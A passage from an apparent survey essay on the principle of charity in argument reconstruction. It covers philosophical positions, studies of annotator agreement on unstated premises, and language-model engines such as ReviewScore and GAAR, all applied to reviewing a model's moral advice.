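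Mayes points out in the university course text *Rational Reconstruction and the Principle of Charity* that people often reason without fully understanding what they are saying. There may then be no exact original meaning to recover, and the reconstructor has to choose the reading that makes the most logical sense. This is a good reason to clarify vague passages, but it doesn't apply to the loan reply, which is clear at the point where it goes wrong.

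"Strongest" is also ambiguous. Lewiński's example is "I wouldn't go out with him, because mathematicians are so boring". Adler would take the strongest reading to be the boldest, that all mathematicians are boring, because it is the easiest to test. Other writers would choose the easiest to defend, that some mathematicians are boring.

Even the second approach leaves a choice, because a premise that is easy to defend may give little support to the conclusion. Lewiński considers the argument "Don't trust him, he's a liar". If "liar" means someone who has lied at least once, the premise is almost certainly true but gives little reason for distrust. If it means a habitual liar, the argument is much better but the premise needs more evidence. A reconstructor told to be charitable could reasonably choose either reading.

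Johnson, in *Charity Begins at Home* (1981), found a similar problem with his own rule that reconstructors should add the weakest premise that will do. Scriven had completed the argument "She's a redhead, so she's probably quick tempered" with the premise that most redheaded women are quick-tempered. Johnson thought it would be easier to defend the wider claim that most redheads are, because the arguer would not have to explain why hair colour affects only women's tempers. (Strictly speaking, neither claim implies the other, since most redheads could be quick-tempered even if most redheaded women were not.)

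Johnson's main complaint was that charity can excuse bad reasoning. In 1981, senators questioned William French Smith, the nominee for US Attorney General, about his membership of two clubs that discriminated against women and minorities. Smith replied that the country had not reached the point where belonging to an all-men's club, the Girl Scouts or the Davis Cup tennis team was evidence of discrimination. The tennis team is a poor comparison, and a charitable critic could delete all the comparisons. Johnson objected that this would leave almost no argument, and he thought Smith should have to answer for the comparisons he had made.

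Johnson wrote that when a critic has to build a nearly new argument out of a careless one, "This is not charity; it is welfare!" He proposed reserving full charitable analysis for fully expressed arguments by serious arguers on serious matters. That would be too restrictive for reviewing a model, because moral advice is rarely fully expressed. It usually leaves out its moral premises, even when the user's problem is serious.

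### Is the advice right, or did the model argue well?

Much of this disagreement comes from people asking different questions. Govier's *A Dialogic Exercise* is a dialogue about it between two characters, Charmides and Lysis. Charmides studies arguments to find out whether their conclusions are true. He fills gaps with any true or plausible premise that improves the argument, and he doesn't much care whether the author had it in mind. Lysis wants to know how well the author has supported the conclusion. He adds a premise only if there is good evidence that the author accepted it or that what they said logically commits them to it.

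The two policies differ most on arguments that look bad, which Charmides repairs and Lysis tends to reject. Lysis complains that Charmides attributes his own ideas to other people. Charmides replies that an argument is public once somebody has stated it, and that its author's beliefs don't matter.

Charmides and Lysis each have a sensible policy for their own question. The man deciding whether to lend the money should think like Charmides, because the argument about his rent is useful to him whoever thought of it. A reviewer who wants to know whether the model reasons well about money and friendship should think like Lysis. The reconstructor supplied the argument about the rent, so the reviewer would learn nothing from it about the model's reasoning.

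Using Charmides's method to answer Lysis's question causes problems, and Govier makes roughly this objection to Adler. A critic who improves the premises learns whether the conclusion follows from the improved premises, not whether it follows from the ones the author gave. If the critic only wanted to know whether the conclusion is true, there would be little reason to interpret the author's argument, because the critic could collect everything relevant to the conclusion instead.

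Aikin and Casey (2016), in *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, treat undeserved improvement of an argument as a fallacy. A straw man is weaker than the person's real argument, and an "iron man" is stronger. Aikin and Casey accept that some improvements are appropriate. Clear examples of the fallacy seem hard to find. In *OSSA Day 3*, a blog post about an earlier talk, they report that the philosopher James Freeman largely agreed with their thesis but thought that their examples "stink".

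According to Stevens, one drawback of such improvements is that the arguer loses the chance to learn from criticism of what they actually said. When the arguer is a model, its developers lose this chance. The loan reply would be a fairly clear example if a reviewer credited the model with the argument about the rent. The developers could address the model's treatment of a late payment as proof of permanent default, but only if the review mentions it.

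### Moderate charity

Govier bases moderate charity on the purpose of arguing. People who offer arguments are normally trying to give good reasons for things they believe, so a reader should presume this until there is evidence against it. The presumption does not apply to advertisements and propaganda, and it never requires the reader to think that the reasons are good.

Two of Govier's examples show how charitable she thinks a reconstructor should be. The president of Atomic Energy of Canada said that reactor waste "can be safely disposed of" deep underground. "Safely" could mean with no risk or with a small, acceptable one. The sentence doesn't indicate which, so Govier chooses the second reading, which is more likely to be true. In the other example, someone writes to a newspaper that Calgary is an unfriendly city because the people at the zoo were unfriendly to him. The word "because"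 and the setting indicate an argument, so she reads it as one and calls it hasty. By the same standard, the loan reply also contains a hasty argument.

Govier also disputes that fairness always favours the generous reading. During the Cold War, a newspaper columnist wrote that it was certain that nuclear weapons "will not disappear". He could have meant that they would never disappear, or only that they would last another ten or twenty years. The column had perhaps 100,000 readers, and some of them might have accepted the weaker claim and come away believing the stronger one. Govier thinks a critic with an audience of their own would have a duty to point out the ambiguity, even though a more generous reading was available. This reasoning applies at least as strongly to a model that gives similar advice to very large numbers of people.

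Moderate charity doesn't settle every case. Govier admits that the evidence rarely supports two readings exactly equally, and that it is unclear which is more plausible when one has doubtful premises and good reasoning and the other has good premises and doubtful reasoning. In a much later preface, she says she should have paid more attention to the idea that the search for truth can justify charity, though she would still defend only the moderate kind. She also finds that textbooks mostly teach the strong version. Many also tell students to be accurate, but give little advice on what to do when accuracy and charity conflict.

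How charitable the reconstructor should be may also depend on the author. Jacquette (1996) defends a strong form of charity, in which the critic reconstructs the most compelling valid inference the author might have intended. But he says this is truly justified only if people who leave premises unstated can usually give good arguments and intend to.

Evidence could show whether a language model meets the first half of this condition, and the answer could differ between models. If a model reliably gives good arguments when asked to spell out every step, a reviewer has some reason to trust it when it is brief. But the reviewer would have to collect this evidence without charity. If reviewers have already used strong charity to repair a model's arguments, its record will look good whether or not it reasons well.

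### Charity to one side of a dispute

Lewiński noticed that most discussions of charity consider only the person who gives the argument. In a dispute there is also a critic, and a reading that helps one of them often hurts the other. He calls this the paradox of charity.

In his example, a student says that the weekend "wasn't that bad" because "some of us managed to get a ticket" to a sold-out concert. A friend who has heard that it was a disaster asks how many "some" is. In ordinary conversation the word suggests at least three people, but in logic one is enough. Suppose only one of them got a ticket. If an analyst reads "some" as "at least one", the student's premise is true and the friend's objection is a quibble, but if the analyst reads it as "at least three", the objection is correct.

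Lewiński concludes that people arguing have no general duty to be charitable to each other, as long as they avoid implausible readings. He thinks analysts should use charity only when nothing else resolves a doubt about meaning, and that who benefits should then depend on the context. Charity should favor the person defending the claim in a constructive discussion, and the critic when the purpose is to test the claim. He adds that the defender caused the problem by being vague, perhaps on purpose.

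Softening a model's claim can make a user's good objection look irrelevant. Suppose the model says the man will never see the money again, and he answers, "But she did pay me back." That is a strong objection, but if the reviewer has already softened the claim to "she may be late", the man seems to have missed the point. A reviewer who is testing a model's reasoning should therefore be slow to soften what it wrote. However, a reviewer who took every loose phrase in its worst sense would mostly find careless wording rather than faults in the reasoning.

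### Does anyone owe a model charity?

Stevens (2021) argues in *Charity for Moral Reasons?* that arguers have a pro tanto moral duty to be charitable to each other. Anyone who starts an argument with another person at least pretends to take that person's reasons seriously. Doing so without really trying to understand those reasons deceives the other person and humiliates them by treating them as less than an equal. It can also harm them, because people feel less valued when others don't try to understand them, and they may lose influence over decisions that affect them.

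This is a good reply to Johnson's restriction to serious arguers. Many people argue badly because they can't do better, often through no fault of their own, and Stevens thinks they deserve the same respect as anyone else. She accepts that less charity is necessary between well-matched opponents who both know they are in a contest.

Her argument doesn't support strong charity, which can replace a person's reasons with somebody else's. In her later paper she calls this egocentric charity, because the reader looks for a version that seems strong to the reader. In emic charity, the reader looks for what makes the reason seem strong to the arguer.

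Suppose someone says a couple should consult the groom's grandmother about the wedding date because she is the eldest. An egocentric reader might add the premise that older people have more experience of weddings. An emic reader might find out that in this family the eldest has a right to be asked, regardless of her experience. Stevens recommends combining the two approaches, for example by first understanding the reason as the arguer sees it and then asking what someone with a different outlook could find in it.

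Stevens writes about people, and in a note she sets aside arguments that come from AI. Her moral reasons for charity depend on the arguer's dignity and wellbeing, so they apply to a model only if it has something like these. A reviewer can leave that question open and still have a reason to read a model's advice fairly, because an unfair reading would mislead the people who rely on the review.

Stevens also discusses Pruś and Sikora's (2023) proposal that readers should reach a charitable interpretation by talking to the arguer about what they meant. She thinks this can help but cannot replace charity, because the reader first has to notice that more than one reading is possible, and the arguer may be unable to put the point any better.

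Asking a model costs almost nothing, but the answer may not be a clarification. Lewiński imagines a speaker whose vague argument is in trouble until somebody else suggests a cogent version of it. The speaker gratefully replies that this was what they had been trying to say. A model that is asked to explain the loan reply could just as easily mention the rent for the first time. The man would then have a better argument, but the reviewer would have no evidence that it was the original one. (Whether a model has an original meaning to be faithful to is a separate question.)

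### Ordinary brevity and missing steps

Too little charity also produces errors. Suppose a user finds a wallet and the model's reply is, "Post it back to her. Her address is inside." The reply doesn't state that the wallet belongs to her or that people should return what others have lost. A reviewer who reported these omissions as faults would be mistaken, because people normally leave such premises unstated.

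Lumer, in *Interpreting Arguments* (2002), offers a useful way to tell brevity from a real gap. He wants reconstructions to be as strong as possible, but the reconstructor may add only what the author accepts and a reader can infer from the text with reasonable effort. If the argument is hard to complete, or could be completed in several ways, the author should have completed it.

The wallet reply passes this test, since nearly everyone would complete it in the same way. The loan reply fails because a reconstructor could get from "late" to "never" in several ways, such as supposing that the friend has lost her job, is about to move abroad, or has quarrelled with the man since last year. Each is a new factual claim that nothing in the conversation supports.

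Moral premises are harder to judge. The advice to leave the father with dementia at home included no reason for putting his wishes before his safety. A reconstructor could add that he has a right to decide, that he would be miserable in a care home, or that the risk is small if carers come every day. Each of these premises makes a different argument, so by Lumer's test the model left out a step.

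In the advice about the sister's affair, reconstructors would probably agree on roughly which premise is missing, even if they disagreed about how general to make it. It seems unfair to blame the model for omitting it, because "she would want to know" makes the point clear enough for most purposes.

Lumer also requires a reconstruction to show which parts come from the author and which from the interpreter. Square brackets mark added premises, but they don't show where the reconstructor has softened a claim or left one out. For example, a reconstructor who writes "She may not pay you back on time" has repaired the loan reply without marking the change.

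The reconstructor may repair an argument without noticing. Stevens agrees with Fabio Paglieri that people complete short arguments automatically, to save mental effort, and she reserves "charity" for a deliberate decision to look for a stronger reading. If they are right, an instruction to be less charitable will not stop all the repairs, because some happen before the reconstructor decides anything. Paglieri's point is about people, and only experiments could show how often they or language models repair a flawed argument in this way. In a single review, the simplest protection is to copy the model's own words next to each line of the reconstruction, so that anyone can see when "certainly never" has turned into "may not".

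## Do different people find the same argument in the same text?

Copying the model's words next to each line shows what one person changed, but someone else might have written a different reconstruction. To find out how often this happens, researchers give several people the same text and instructions and compare the results. Most of these researchers work in computational linguistics and want labelled texts for training and testing software, so they tend to use student essays, tweets and short opinion pieces.

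People in these studies usually agree about a text's main conclusion. They agree less about how the reasons connect, and they often supply different unstated premises when they have to write them in their own words.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two people read 100 short arguments and say of each whether a premise is missing. They give the same answer for 80 of them. This sounds good, but two people tossing coins would agree on about 50. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

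kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

Chance agreement depends on how often each person gives each answer. If two people each say that a premise is missing in 90 of 100 arguments, they would agree on about 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they agreed on only 80, kappa would be slightly below zero.

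Researchers often call a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate". Klaus Krippendorff's stricter scale treats only values of 0.8 and above as reliable, and values from 0.67 to 0.8 as marginally reliable. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha measure agreement in larger groups, and their values mean roughly the same thing.

A single score for a whole reconstruction would hide where people differ. In the paragraph about the sister's affair, two people could identify the same conclusion and two reasons but disagree about whether the reasons are joint and which moral premise is missing. Kappa also requires a fixed list of answers. It suits questions like "Is this sentence a claim?" and "Does this sentence support that one?", but two people who write a missing premise in their own words will rarely write the same sentence. Researchers then have to compare the wording or ask someone whether the two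 premises mean the same thing.

### Claims and the links between them

Stab and Gurevych (2016), in *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, had three people mark up 80 student essays using 31 pages of guidelines. One had taken part in an earlier study, and the other two learned the task from the guidelines alone. Agreement (kappa) was 0.88 for the essay's main claim and 0.83 for premises, but only 0.64 for the claims in between, which bear on the main claim and usually have premises of their own. Annotators often labeled these claims as premises. In a chain of reasons the same sentence is both, so the two are easy to confuse, and calling such a claim a premise may not be a mistake.

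Kappa was 0.71 for support links between sentences, but when one annotator drew a support link, another drew the same link only about 60% of the time. Agreement was worse in paragraphs with several claims or with chains of reasons. Stab and Gurevych did not ask their annotators to distinguish joint from separate reasons, partly because the distinction is often ambiguous in real texts. The scores therefore don't measure agreement on this distinction, which can change the verdict on an argument.

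Peldszus and Stede (2013), in *Ranking the annotators*, included that choice when they tested full argument diagrams. Their annotators were 26 undergraduates who had to take part for a course. They got a five-minute introduction, read six pages of guidelines, and then diagrammed 23 German texts. Peldszus and Stede had written the texts themselves, with five segments each (a segment is a sentence or clause) and nothing irrelevant to the argument. The students had to make several decisions about every segment:

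| Decision | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Does it speak for the author or for an imagined opponent? | 0.52 |
| Is it the main claim, a support or an attack? | 0.58 |
| What kind of support or attack is it? | 0.47 |
| Does it work alone or jointly with another segment? | 0.46 |
| What does it support or attack? | 0.49 |
| All of these together | 0.38 |

The last figure means that two students gave a segment exactly the same description 44% of the time, compared with 8% expected by chance. They would have agreed on a whole five-segment diagram less often.

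One of the texts argues that energy-saving bulbs contain toxic substances and should therefore be taken off the market, unless they are virtually unbreakable. A student could treat the exception for unbreakable bulbs as an attack on the conclusion. It could also be an undercut, because toxic substances that never escape the bulb are a weak reason for a ban. Across all the texts, when one student called an opponent's objection an undercut, another chose the same label only 15% of the time and called it a direct attack on a claim 47% of the time. Peldszus and Stede doubt that perfect agreement on this distinction is possible, because it often depends on interpretation.

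Some of the disagreement came from carelessness. A few students nearly always chose the first segment as the main claim, even when the wording of the next one ruled this out. Among the six students who were best at finding the main claim, kappa for the complete description rose to 0.69. This is much better, but the texts were very short and written so that every segment had a role in the argument.

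Annotators tend to agree less when larger units are compared. *LPAttack* (2022) reports a kappa of 0.63 when annotators' analyses of debates were compared part by part, and 0.49 when the three parts of each debate counted as one unit. A drop is expected because two people who agree on each of three parts 80% of the time will agree on all three only about half the time, if their disagreements are independent.

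### Premises that nobody stated

The highest agreement on missing premises comes from a study that left people very little freedom. In *Finding enthymemes in real-world texts*, Razuvayevskaya and Teufel (2017) studied enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated part, in sentences containing "let alone". In "Even the house could not accommodate them, let alone the room", the missing premise is that the room is smaller than the house.

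The two researchers independently annotated 100 such sentences. They first decided whether each sentence contained enough context to recover a missing premise, and agreed with a kappa of 0.73. For the 90 sentences where both said yes, they each chose one of 11 relations, such as "smaller than" or "precondition for", and agreed with a kappa of 0.75. They then filled in the relation's template, such as "X is smaller than Y", with words from the sentence. In 69 of the 71 cases where they chose the same relation, their premises were identical or nearly so.

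That is 97%, but it leaves out the sentences they had already disagreed on. They wrote the same premise for 69 (77%) of the 90 sentences that both thought had a recoverable premise. For "They couldn't organise a strike, let alone a revolution", one wrote that a strike is smaller than a revolution and the other that it is easier.

Agreement on arguments in moral advice would probably be far lower than even 77%. Razuvayevskaya and Teufel had designed the categories together, and "let alone" shows which two things to compare. They expect lower agreement for arguments with "because" or "therefore", since these words can introduce many kinds of reasoning.

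Becker, Staniek and colleagues gave people more freedom in *Enriching Argumentative Texts with Implicit Knowledge*. Two native speakers with a background in linguistics independently worked through 464 pairs of connected sentences from 112 short German texts on questions such as whether universities should charge tuition fees. For each pair, they added the fewest and simplest sentences that would make the connection explicit. On average, only 10% of the words they added overlapped.

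The two then corrected each other's work, which raised the overlap to 36%. Two new people each merged the corrected versions into one, and their results overlapped by 57%. A fifth person compared the two merged versions and accepted them as equivalent in 68% of cases.

Word overlap understates the agreement in the first result. "People of higher age have more experience" and "People in retirement age are considered more experienced" fill the same gap but share few words. The 57% shows that people can settle on a common version once they see each other's. It is not evidence that they find the same premise independently, because both people doing the merging had the same two drafts in front of them.

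In a follow-up with English versions of the texts, Becker, Korfhage and Frank (2019), in *Implicit Knowledge in Argumentative Texts*, used two trained experts. A computer measure of difference in meaning put their first attempts about as close together as the merged German ones, so training may achieve some of what mutual correction did. (The comparison is rough, because the measure used different word data for each language.)

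One of their texts is an argument that capital punishment is not a solution because the courts may make mistakes. The added premises are that courts decide on capital punishment and that "Mistakes don't lead to solutions." Another reconstructor might have added that the state should not impose an irreversible punishment on someone who may be innocent. A supporter of the death penalty could easily dismiss the premise about mistakes, since courts also make mistakes about prison sentences, but would find it harder to dismiss the premise about irreversible punishment.

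A single team can also complete the same argument in two ways. In *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) discuss a comment that declawing cats should be illegal because cats need their claws for defence and instinct. The team first suggests the missing premise that declawing would go against nature, and later suggests that most house cats face enemies. The owner of an indoor cat could reject the second premise and still accept the first.

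Habernal and colleagues first looked for a premise that would make the same reason support the opposite conclusion, such as "most house cats don't face enemies". They then reversed it to get the second premise. Crowd workers used this procedure to write premises for 1,970 arguments. People can use it to find a premise that matters, but the author may not have had that premise in mind.

### Five readers and 1,482 tweets

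The largest recent study of this kind is *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026). Five annotators looked for unstated premises and conclusions in 1,482 tweets about Covid vaccines or immigration, with at least three working independently on each tweet. They counted an unstated claim only if it took a stance on one of the two topics. When they found one, they wrote out the whole argument, including an argumentation scheme or a description of the pattern of reasoning.

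The annotators' training consisted of a two-hour session on argumentation theory, a joint reading of the guidelines, and a practice batch with feedback. They reported that the work was tiring and that they got noticeably worse at it after two hours a day.

Annotators' agreement on whether a tweet left a relevant claim unstated had an alpha of 0.52. It fell to 0.45 when they also had to agree on whether the missing part was a premise or the conclusion. The scores for individual batches ranged from 0.22 to 0.75, which Pastor and Oostdijk attribute mainly to which annotators worked on each batch. Three of the annotators agreed well enough with each other that the task would have seemed fairly reliable with them alone, but the other two agreed less well with everyone. The same pattern appeared in a set of 186 tweets that all five had annotated, so it wasn't just due to some annotators getting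 harder tweets.

These scores don't measure whether people who found a missing premise found the same one. In one tweet, the writer complains that someone was caught using false data to recommend Covid vaccines for children, and calls this an outrage and "socialist control". One annotator added the premise that if the health authorities did this, it is an outrage and something must be done. Another added the premise that manipulating data and suppressing scrutiny serves an agenda of control. A third found no missing premise. The first two count as agreeing when alpha is calculated, because both added a premise, but a reader who blames the false data on incompetence could accept the first premise and reject the second.

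Two other people, called validators, checked the annotators' work. They could choose the best existing reconstruction or write their own, and they agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. Approving a reconstruction is easier than producing one, so if a reviewer finds a list of premises reasonable, that is only weak evidence that they would have written a similar list.

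### Do argumentation schemes help?

People can still disagree when they reconstruct arguments from a fixed list of schemes. In *A Corpus of Deep Argumentative Structures as an Explanation to Argumentative Relations* (2017), two annotators chose among patterns modelled on schemes such as the argument from consequences. Their kappa was 0.45, even though patterns with similar meanings counted as the same. At two later stages, after they had considered each other's annotations, it was 0.71 and 0.80. People also agreed much better on the German texts after seeing what somebody else had written.

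A list of schemes may also be too short. *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016) mentions that Walton tried to apply 14 schemes to a collection of political arguments, and 37.1% of the arguments fitted none of them. A longer list would cover more arguments but give two reconstructors more ways to disagree.

### Why better guidelines are not enough

Improving the instructions often raises low agreement. While Pastor and Oostdijk were developing their guidelines, three students tested them on successive sets of tweets. Alpha rose from 0.02 to 0.45 after the students were given a clearer definition of which claims counted and had to write out each argument in full.

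Cacean, in *Content Analysis of Argumentation Structures*, his 2024 dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), argues that instructions can only do so much. He distinguishes three sources of divergence, which the paragraph about the sister's affair can illustrate:

- **What a passage contributes.** "She would want to know" could be a reason to tell her, or part of an explanation of why silence would be deceptive.
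- **How finely to divide the reasons.** The paragraph could contain two separate reasons or one reason in two parts.
- **Which relation holds.** If the model had added "but she is very happy at the moment", this could count against telling her at all, or only against the claim that she would want to know.

Cacean examines the main methods from argumentation theory that might settle such questions. One is to make every argument valid. There are usually several ways to do this, and under the principle of charity the reconstructor should choose the one with the most plausible premises. But people with different background beliefs find different premises plausible, so they will choose differently even if they follow the rule perfectly.

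Schemes have a similar problem, because some arguments fit none and others fit several. To decide whether reasons are joint or separate, a reconstructor can ask whether each would give the conclusion some support by itself, but people's intuitions about this differ. The reconstructor can instead ask which rule of inference the author was using, but the text often doesn't make this clear.

Cacean thinks reconstruction can help resolve ambiguities. In an example about affirmative action, he writes out the argument once for each possible reading and compares the results, which can show that one reading makes much more sense. But the comparison relies on judgments of plausibility, so it may not convince someone with different beliefs.

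Strict enough guidelines can always force agreement. If they told everyone to add only the linking conditional, people who had identified the same reasons and conclusion would agree almost perfectly on the missing premise, but they would learn nothing about the principle behind the advice. Cacean makes the general point that rules can become so restrictive that the results no longer answer the researcher's question.

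He supports this with examples and theoretical arguments rather than an experiment, so he shows that some disagreement will remain but not how much. His argument is about people working independently. A group that discusses its reconstructions may well agree, although what it agrees on could depend on who is in the group.

Cacean recommends that researchers who only want to describe how arguments in a text are connected skip premises and conclusions and mark which passages support or attack others. This requires less training, and he thinks full reconstruction would not necessarily produce more agreement. A reviewer who wants to know whether an argument is sound still has to reconstruct its premises, because the unstated ones are often those that most need checking.

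### Treating readers as a sample

Researchers who accept that texts have several readings often give up on measuring reliability and instead explain their choices. Cacean proposes an alternative based on measurement in the natural sciences. Repeated weighings of the same object vary slightly, but a scientist can still tell that one object is heavier than another if the difference between them is large compared with that variation.

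Cacean treats a reconstruction as a measurement. He imagines picking a person at random from everyone with the proper training and asking them to map a text. Some maps are more likely than others, so each text has a probability distribution over possible maps. Researchers can estimate this distribution by asking a sample of trained people to map the text. They can then test whether two texts differ by more than the differences between their readers would explain.

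Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one model's reply gives more separate reasons than another's, and randomly assigns four trained people to each reply. They count 2, 2, 3 and 5 reasons in the first reply and 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the second, so the second average is higher by half a reason. If the replies were alike, every way of dividing these eight counts into two groups of four would be equally likely. There are 70 ways, and 58 of them give a gap at least that large, so differences between readers could easily explain the result.

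If the counts had been 2, 2, 3 and 3 for the first reply and 4, 4, 5 and 5 for the second, only 2 of the 70 divisions (about 3%) would give a gap this large. The researcher would then have good evidence that the replies differ, even if no two people had drawn the same map.

Cacean's own test is more complicated because it has to assign probabilities to whole maps. To compare two maps, he matches the boxes that represent the same claim, then counts the changes needed to turn one map into the other. There are so many possible maps that the calculations quickly become impractical. He suggests ways around this but leaves it to later research to show that the method works on realistic cases.

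The comparison with weighing is limited because a text may not have one correct reconstruction the way an object has one true weight. The method also can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. If the training teaches people to treat all reasons as separate, their maps will agree closely and may all be wrong. But the method can keep a researcher from mistaking a difference between readers for a difference between texts. The same reasoning would apply to other features of a reconstruction, including whether a reviewer judges it sound.

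### Mistakes and legitimate readings

Two different reconstructions may both be defensible, or one may be a mistake. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) studies a related task, in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. It groups the causes of disagreement into uncertainty about what the sentences mean, gaps in the instructions, and the behaviour of the annotators.

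All of these can affect a reconstruction. The word "deceiving" in the sister paragraph is ambiguous. If one person adds a general moral principle and another adds only a linking conditional, their instructions probably didn't specify which to prefer. Someone who writes that the user should keep quiet has misread the paragraph.

Pastor and Oostdijk found clear errors in some reconstructions. One student who helped develop the guidelines sometimes did good work, but at other times wrote reconstructions that were off-topic or broke the rules for several tweets in a row, especially towards the end of a set. Pastor and Oostdijk left this student out of the final study. They also describe a tweet that sarcastically lists the "choices" open to people who refuse a Covid vaccine. One annotator took it to imply that there is no real choice, since a choice requires two viable options. The other two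 found no unstated claim. This disagreement is about what the tweet's author was using the words to do, so looking up more facts would not resolve it.

In a later paper, *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) looked for features of the tweets that divided readers. In a group of 15 such tweets, reports of what somebody else had said were about twice as common as in other contested tweets, and they often came with an ironic comment or a rhetorical question. The group is small, but the result suggests that disagreement depends partly on the text, not only on the reader.

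Showing people each other's reconstructions can help find mistakes. Someone who missed a sentence will usually withdraw their version, but someone with a good reason for a different reading can point to the words that support it. The test is imperfect because people may give in to a confident colleague or keep defending a mistake. They may also agree from the start because they all repaired the argument in the same way without noticing.

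If careful people still disagree after comparing their reconstructions, the text may have a gap that, by Lumer's test, its author should have filled.

### What to expect with a model's moral advice

No published study seems to have asked several people to independently reconstruct the same moral justification from a language model as premises and a conclusion. The closest is perhaps *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), in which people labelled steps of models' moral reasoning by ethical framework to check another model's labels. But two people could agree that a step appeals to consequences and still disagree about which consequences matter, or about the principle that connects them to the verdict.

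*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) studies people's own moral judgments. Three annotators judged each case and chose the considerations behind their judgment from a list. The paper keeps the different rationales instead of reducing them to one correct answer, because people can reach the same verdict for different reasons. If two people reconstructing a model's argument approve of its advice for different reasons, each may be inclined to supply their own reason as the missing premise.

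Annotators also seem to agree more about moral texts when they have experience with a project's definitions. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five annotators judged whether 150 passages contained moralising language. Agreement was highest among the three experts, who had each spent more than a year on the project. Their agreement alone doesn't show whether they had become better readers or had learned to apply the same definitions.

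The evidence suggests that people would nearly always agree on what a model is advising and usually on which sentences give reasons. They would probably agree only moderately on whether those reasons support the advice jointly or separately. Without templates, their versions of the missing moral premise would often differ in wording and quite often in content. A model's advice should be easier to analyze than tweets in one way, because it generally has complete sentences and little sarcasm. But the missing premise is usually a moral principle, which people can make as narrow or as general as they like.

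It is harder to predict how often these differences would change the verdict on soundness, because none of the agreement studies asked a reviewer to judge the competing reconstructions. People who disagree about the premises could still mostly agree on the verdict. The choice between versions of the argument from deception changed Ruth's verdict but not Omar's. Researchers could find out which case is more common by giving each reviewer several people's reconstructions of the same advice.

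## How well do language models reconstruct arguments?

Language models can usually turn a paragraph into a list of premises and a conclusion, and when a logic program checks their work, they can make almost every list valid. It is harder to tell how often the list is faithful to the paragraph. Most of the evidence comes from peer reviews, opinion columns and debate handbooks, and in some of the main comparisons a language model judged faithfulness.

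### Drafting, checking and redrafting

One of the most developed methods began as a way to check peer reviews. Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, wanted to find criticisms that rest on false claims about the paper under review. Reviewers often leave such claims unstated, so the researchers built a program, which they call an engine, to reconstruct each criticism first. It works in five steps:

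1. A language model copies out the reviewer's conclusion and reasons word for word.
2. Using these and the paper, the model drafts a full list of premises, including unstated ones. It also translates each line into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for words like "all", "not" and "if", and keeps a key to what the other symbols mean.
3. A solver, which is a program that looks for a way to make the premises true and the conclusion false, tests whether the translated argument is valid. If it isn't, or if the conclusion is already among the premises, the model goes back to step 2.
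4. The model translates the formulas back into English.
5. The model compares this English version with the original criticism and judges whether it is faithful. If not, the model returns to step 2 with a list of objections.

The engine stops when a reconstruction passes both tests, or after ten rounds. Without step 4, the engine could prove one argument valid and then present a slightly different one, because the solver checks only the formulas.

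With Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the model, 89.5% of first drafts were valid, but human annotators gave them an average of only 2.91 out of 5 for faithfulness. After an average of about three rounds, every reconstruction was valid and the average for faithfulness was 4.47. (A score of 4 means that one or two minor details need to change.)

In one case, a reviewer remarked that the authors could have tried another approach and that the results would be interesting. The conclusion in the model's unaided draft was that the authors should have tried it, a much stronger claim. In the engine's final version, the conclusion was only that the approach would have been interesting to evaluate.

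The checks can also miss an omitted premise. Another reviewer complained that a paper did not show whether a model could break unfamiliar questions into parts, and did not explain how the model combined its partial answers. The final reconstruction has a premise for the first complaint but not the second, yet Ryu and colleagues present it as faithful. Either complaint is enough to prove the conclusion, so the solver can still prove it without the second. But refuting the first complaint would make the reconstruction unsound, even though the second may be correct.

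### Judging one premise at a time

Models and people agreed more about which criticisms were false when they rated the premises of a reconstruction than when they rated the criticism as a whole. Fifteen graduate students in AI, working in groups of three, rated the truth of each whole criticism and then of every premise in its reconstruction. Eight language models did the same. Ryu and colleagues compare the two kinds of rating for four of the models, using a version of kappa, a measure of agreement, that gives partial credit for near misses. Gemini 2.5 Flash's kappa with the human ratings rose from 0.12 for whole criticisms to 0.40 when the model and the students rated the premises and a formula combined the scores. GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.35.

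A likely reason is that many criticisms mix true and false claims. Someone who rates a whole criticism has to decide how much each claim matters, and usually doesn't write that decision down. Rating each premise separately removes the need for that decision, or at least makes it visible.

This is encouraging for reviews of moral advice, but these premises were mostly about what a paper contained, which a rater can look up. The same approach should help with a premise like "Your sister does not know about the affair", but probably less with "You should not deceive your sister", because two careful raters can read it the same way and still disagree.

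The students agreed only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha for their ratings of arguments ranged from 0.31 to 0.60 across the five groups. All three members of a group rated the same machine-made list, and they skipped any list they thought unfaithful, so these figures measure only agreement about whether given premises are true. No student wrote their own list. If they had, they would probably also have disagreed about what the premises were, as people did in the studies of human annotators.

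### From peer reviews to any argument

The ReviewScore engine treated every argument as if its premises were meant to guarantee its conclusion. This suits many technical criticisms, but it distorts arguments that generalise from examples or compare cases. Ryu, Chu and colleagues therefore built a more general engine called GAAR, described in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026).

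GAAR gives the model a description and a template for each type of argument. One version uses four types: deduction, induction (generalising from cases), abduction (inferring the best explanation) and analogy. Another uses 60 types from Walton's catalogue of argumentation schemes.

The model now looks for fallacies before drafting anything. If it finds a formal fallacy, which is a mistake in an argument's logical form, the engine skips the validity test and leaves the argument invalid. For example, one text in the dataset argues that cultures would disagree widely about issues like punishment if there were no objective moral absolutes, that they do disagree widely, and that there are therefore no such absolutes. This doesn't follow, because cultures could also disagree if there were moral absolutes and many people were wrong about them. To make the argument valid, the engine would have had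 to add something that hid this mistake.

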